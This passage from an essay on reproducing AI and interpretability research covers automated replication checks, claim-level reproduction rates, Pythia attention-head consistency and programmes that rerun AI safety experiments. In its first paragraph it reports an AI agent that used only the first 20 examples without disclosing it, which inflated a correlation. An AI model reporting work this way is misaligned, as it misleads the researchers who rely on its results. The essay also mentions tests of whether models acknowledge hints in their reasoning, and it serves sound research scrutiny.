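That figure is not a revision rate. Humans wrote only 10 of the 30 projects, and AI agents produced the rest. The system ran each check three times and failed the project if any run failed, and a missing software package or a broken notebook was enough to count as a failure. Some problems did affect the results. In one agent's project, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on rerunning, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing it. The system caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers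 had identified and raised 51 that they had missed.

The failure rate is lower when counted by claim instead of by project. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an automated attempt to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 scientific papers. The attempt reproduced 77% of the claims, came close on 3% and failed on 19%. But most of the revised claims about neurons would have needed revision even if their results had reproduced perfectly. For example, the sentiment neuron's reported accuracy was correct, but rerunning the original code would not have shown how much information about sentiment the other 4,095 units carried.

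Anyone attempting a new replication also has to specify what should recur. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine training runs each. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in every run, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A researcher who looked for such a head in a fixed position would often have wrongly reported that the result failed to replicate.

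Roe's proposed team now works as Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 to replicate AI safety studies. The team rebuilds each experiment from the paper's description, compares the results and then looks for anything odd. Roe expected most replications to find that everything works, with at most two very minor issues. Even then, many claims could still be narrowed, because a result can replicate exactly and support less than its authors concluded.

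*Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* (2026) describes the next step, a pilot in which one part-time undergraduate repeats selected experiments whenever a new model appears, for up to about $5,000 each. The examples include testing whether models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning and whether they pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The paper doesn't describe any of the examples as a re-test of a particular neuron or direction. Newer models may have been trained on the original papers and recognise the experiment. Re-tests of most of the 18 cases would avoid this problem, since the weights of an old, openly available model don't change.
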